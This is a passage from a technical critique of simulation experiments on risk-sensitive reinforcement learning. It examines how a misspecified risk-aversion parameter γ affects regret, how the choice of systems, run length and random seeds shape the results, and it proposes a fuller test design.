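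The sign of the gap in a long run is known without simulation, because the misspecification loss Δ cannot be negative. The simulations are more informative about short runs, where differences in learning regret can hide the loss or add to it. But a curve of total regret combines the loss with the learning regret, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the wrong parameter itself. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a similar criticism of benchmark tests, which show which algorithm did best but not why. Of 144 experimental papers on reinforcement learning at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, 91% ran benchmark tests and only 35% ran controlled experiments on how an algorithm works.

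### The choice of systems

Xu and colleagues changed the published costs of two systems to make the effect of γ easier to see. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend "diagnostic environments", which isolate or exaggerate one issue so that an experiment can detect it. They are more cautious about modifying established problems, partly because new results can then no longer be compared with earlier ones. A diagnostic test can show that an effect exists and can be large, but not how often it is large in practice.

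The one-step control problem shows how much the loss depends on the cost function. Suppose the squared state has weight q, so the total cost is qx₀² + u² + qx₁², and the state again starts at 1. If the true γ is 0.1, a risk-neutral controller loses the following amounts.

| Weight q on the state | Loss per episode |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 |
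| 1 | 0.00073 |
| 5 | 0.032 |

For small q the loss is about γ²q⁴/2, so a weight ten times as large means a loss about 10,000 times as large.

When systems are drawn at random, the results still depend on the distribution chosen. If q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, half of the systems have a loss above 0.0001. If q is instead drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1, only 10% do. Xu and colleagues drew just one random system, and Patterson and colleagues warn that random problems tend not to be much like the ones researchers care about.

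The choice of problem can also hide the effect. In the main two-arm test of Sani and colleagues, one arm was best for every ρ, so no wrong value could have caused a lasting loss. More runs do not correct for this. Yekkehkhany and colleagues averaged 100,000 runs for each setting of their algorithms, so chance cannot explain why the best setting differed between pairs of arms. They define regret as the probability of choosing the wrong arm, which does not measure how much is lost with each mistake.

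### What a γ of 0.1 means

As noted earlier, multiplying every cost by s has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying γ by s, so a value of γ has no meaning without the scale of the costs. The reason is that the exponential score becomes

(1/γ) log E exp(γsZ) = s × (1/(sγ)) log E exp(sγZ),

and the factor s in front doesn't change which policy scores best. For example, a control problem with a state cost of 0.5, a control cost of 1 and a γ of 0.1 has the same best policy as one with costs of 0.001 and 0.002 and a γ of 50.

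The unit of γ is therefore 1 divided by the unit of cost. *Stable Policy Learning* similarly notes that the unit of the weight on variance is the inverse of the unit of welfare. Raskin and Cochran (1986), in *Interpretations and Transformations of Scale for the Pratt-Arrow Absolute Risk Aversion Coefficient*, found a good deal of confusion about these units in farm economics. The studies' upper limits for "almost risk-neutral" ranged from 0.000001 to 0.005, for outcomes as different as hog prices and yearly farm income. A coefficient that looks small can also imply strong risk aversion. At 0.00005 per dollar, which some of the studies treated as risk-neutral, an extra dollar is worth only about a seventh as much at an income of $50,000 as at $10,000.

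An analyst who applies a risk-aversion coefficient in the wrong unit effectively assumes the wrong degree of risk aversion. On a 100-acre farm, 0.0001 per dollar of yearly income corresponds to 0.01 per dollar of income per acre, so an analyst who applies 0.0001 to income per acre assumes 1% of the right value. Raskin and Cochran ranked ten ways of irrigating cotton with and without converting the coefficients in this way. For farmers with coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.0004, the strategy that ranked first without the conversion was not among the top four with it.

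Dividing γ by the largest value for which the best policy has a finite score gives a measure without units, since rescaling the costs changes both by the same factor. In the one-dimensional version of the main comparison by Xu and colleagues, this limit is about 0.78, so the true γ of 0.1 is about 13% of it. The agent is therefore only mildly risk-averse by this measure.

### One true value and three wrong ones

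Of the three wrong values that Xu and colleagues tested, only 0 and 0.2 are equally far from the true value of 0.1. Their comparison of underestimates with overestimates therefore depends on one pair of values around one true value.

If the system is known, a fuller comparison takes little computing. In the one-dimensional example, the recursion with the assumed value gives the gains K_t. To score these gains at the true γ, one starts from S₃ = 0.5 and works backwards with

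S_t = 0.5 + K_t² + (1 + K_t)² S_{t+1} / (1 − γS_{t+1}).

If the state starts at zero, the score is

−[log(1 − γS₁) + log(1 − γS₂) + log(1 − γS₃)] / (2γ),

and subtracting the best score gives Δ.

| True γ | Assumed 0 | Assumed 0.1 | Assumed 0.3 | Assumed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0046 | 0.024 |
| 0.3 | 0.014 | 0.0070 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0 |

The loss from assuming neutrality is about 120 times as large when the true γ is 0.5 as when it is 0.1, whereas the quadratic law would predict 25 times. Tests at 0.1 alone could not have revealed this discrepancy. A designer who is unsure of γ can also use the table to choose which value to assume. If the three true values are equally likely, assuming 0.3 gives the lowest average loss of the four options, 0.009 per episode, compared with 0.039 for assuming neutrality.

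### The length of the run

A short run can hide the misspecification loss, and if the loss is small, even tens of thousands of episodes may be too few to reveal it. Suppose a correctly specified learner's regret after N episodes is 5 log N, and a risk-neutral learner has the same learning regret plus the loss of 0.00073 per episode from the one-step problem.

| Episodes | Learning regret | Misspecification loss | Extra regret from the wrong value |
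|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.5 | 0.73 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 46.1 | 7.3 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 57.6 | 73 | 127% |
| 1,000,000 | 69.1 | 730 | 1,057% |

The misspecification loss overtakes learning regret after about 77,000 episodes. If learning regret instead grew like √N, with a constant of one, the loss would overtake it after about 1.9 million episodes.

The loss from assuming the wrong parameter is visible in the slope of the regret curve much sooner than in its height. The correct learner's regret per episode is about 5/N, which falls below the wrong parameter's loss of 0.00073 per episode after about 6,850 episodes. From then on, most of the risk-neutral learner's new regret comes from the wrong parameter, even though most of its total regret still comes from learning.

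Short runs can also exaggerate the importance of γ. In the one-dimensional example, the risk-neutral learner lost more in 500 episodes because of a poor initial guess about the system than it would lose in several thousand episodes at its long-run rate. Patterson and colleagues note that shortening experiments on Atari video games, a standard set of test problems in reinforcement learning, also changes the ranking of algorithms dramatically.

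### Chance differences between runs

Xu and colleagues averaged 150 runs, far more than the one, three or five that Jordan and colleagues found in many highly cited papers. To see how many runs are enough, Jordan and colleagues ran eight algorithms on 14 problems, about 334,000 times for each combination, and treated the results as the truth. They drew smaller samples from these results and calculated 95% confidence intervals with a common resampling method. They concluded that researchers should not rely on these intervals with fewer than 100 runs per combination, and that finding the best of several similar algorithms could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

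With 150 runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.16 standard deviations to either side of the average. It describes only the uncertainty about average regret in one system, with one assumed value and one length of run. To show how much single runs might differ from the average, Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, which is meant to contain a chosen share of all runs and doesn't shrink to zero as more runs are added.

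Averages can also miss rare failures. In one example, a widely used algorithm failed badly in about 5% of runs, so ten runs would contain no failure about 60% of the time. With 150 runs, at least one such failure would almost certainly appear, but there would still be about a 47% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1 run out of 200. In risk-sensitive control, one such run could change the result completely, because a bad estimate of the system can produce a controller with an infinite score.

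To test whether two curves differ, Patterson and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference itself. Xu and colleagues show intervals only for runs with the correct γ. Checking whether the final average for a wrong value falls outside the correct learner's interval ignores the noise in the wrong-value learner's average. If both learners had the same true average and equally variable, independent runs, that average would still fall outside the interval about 17% of the time, not 5%. Waiting until two separate intervals no longer overlap is too strict, because it requires a difference about 41% larger than a direct test would.

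That interval is narrower if both learners use the same random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's chance events. Each pair of runs then shares its luck, and much of that luck cancels when one subtracts one result from the other. If both learners' results have variance σ² and correlation r, the average difference over n pairs has variance

2σ²(1 − r)/n.

Two versions of a simulation can be paired by running them on the same random seeds. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, the estimated difference is as precise as it would be with ten times as many independent runs. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) used 22 shared seeds to compare a simulated economy with and without a basic income. The estimated effect on the Gini index of wealth, a measure of inequality, was −0.039. The paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, whereas treating the same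 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma also notes that pairing makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is negative.

Pairing would be easy in the linear control problem because changing γ̂ does not change how many random numbers the learner draws. The same seed therefore gives both learners the same initial guess and the same noise. Comparing the greedy algorithm with the one that adds noise to its controls takes more care, because the added noise requires extra random numbers. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for the learner and the system in such cases.

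The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the error in γ. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the standard calculation for comparing two algorithms with independent runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 95% level, each algorithm needs about

n = 15.7 σ²/d²

runs. At the standard deviation measured there, five percentage points, a gain of five points takes 16 runs and a gain of two points takes 99. With 150 independent runs, a researcher can reliably detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Since the misspecification loss itself falls with the square of the error in γ, detecting the long-run effect of an error half as large takes about 16 times as many runs.

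### What the simulator takes for granted

In the simulations of Xu and colleagues, the learner uses the same equations and criterion as the simulator, so only its estimates and its value of γ can be wrong. The results therefore apply to an agent with exactly these preferences in exactly this kind of system. They cannot show what a real agent would lose, because nobody has measured that agent's γ or checked that the criterion describes its choices. Measured values were also scarce in the farm studies that Raskin and Cochran reviewed, where most researchers had assumed a coefficient, often based on someone else's study.

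The assumption of normal noise is crucial in this problem. If the probability of a large noise value w fell only like exp(−|w|), every controller in the one-step problem would have an infinite score at every positive γ, not just at values of 1 or more. A designer could learn nothing about such a system from the losses calculated for normal noise.

Measuring what real users lose would require data from them. An experimenter could show users the costs produced by two learners, one with a better-matched parameter, and add a fixed charge to that learner's costs. The charge that makes users indifferent between the two would measure the loss in money, without assuming any formula for their preferences.

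### A better test

A better simulation would use many systems. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates three sources of variation in test results: the learner's random seed, the version of the problem, and noise in the evaluation. More seeds reduce only the variation that comes from seeds. In linear control, the recursion can score every controller exactly, which removes evaluation noise. But 150 runs on each of three systems still give a poor estimate of the average over all systems. If systems and seeds contribute equally to the variance, running each of 450 systems once takes the same number of runs and gives an estimate with about 1/75 of the variance. The experimenter should draw the systems from a distribution that resembles the intended use, and publish that distribution.

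For each system, the experimenter would find the largest workable γ and try, say, 20 fractions of it, from zero to 95%, for both the true and the assumed value. Planning in the known system then gives Δ for all 400 pairs without any learning. For 1,000 systems this takes 400,000 short calculations, whereas a single regret curve takes 1.5 million if the learner updates its controller after every episode and the experimenter averages 150 runs of 10,000 episodes. The experimenter would count pairs with an infinite loss separately, because even one would make the average infinite.

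The learning runs would then need to measure only learning regret. Using shared seeds, the experimenter would record J(π_k) − J(π̂) after each episode and plot it separately from Δ. This would show whether a wrong value also slows learning, which curves of total regret don't show. The runs could stop once learning regret per episode was far below Δ, since N × Δ would account for most of the regret after that.

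Finally, results should be reported on a scale that readers can interpret. In the linear control problem, a loss of Δ is equivalent to a sure extra cost of 2Δ per episode, because the score contains a factor of ½. Patterson and colleagues recommend adding very simple and ideal baselines to show whether a difference matters. In the one-dimensional example with a true γ of 0.1, the risk-neutral controller loses 0.17% of the improvement that the best controller achieves over no control, and at a true γ of 0.3 it loses 1.2%. At 0.5, no control has an infinite score, so the comparison would need a different baseline, such as a fixed controller with a finite score.
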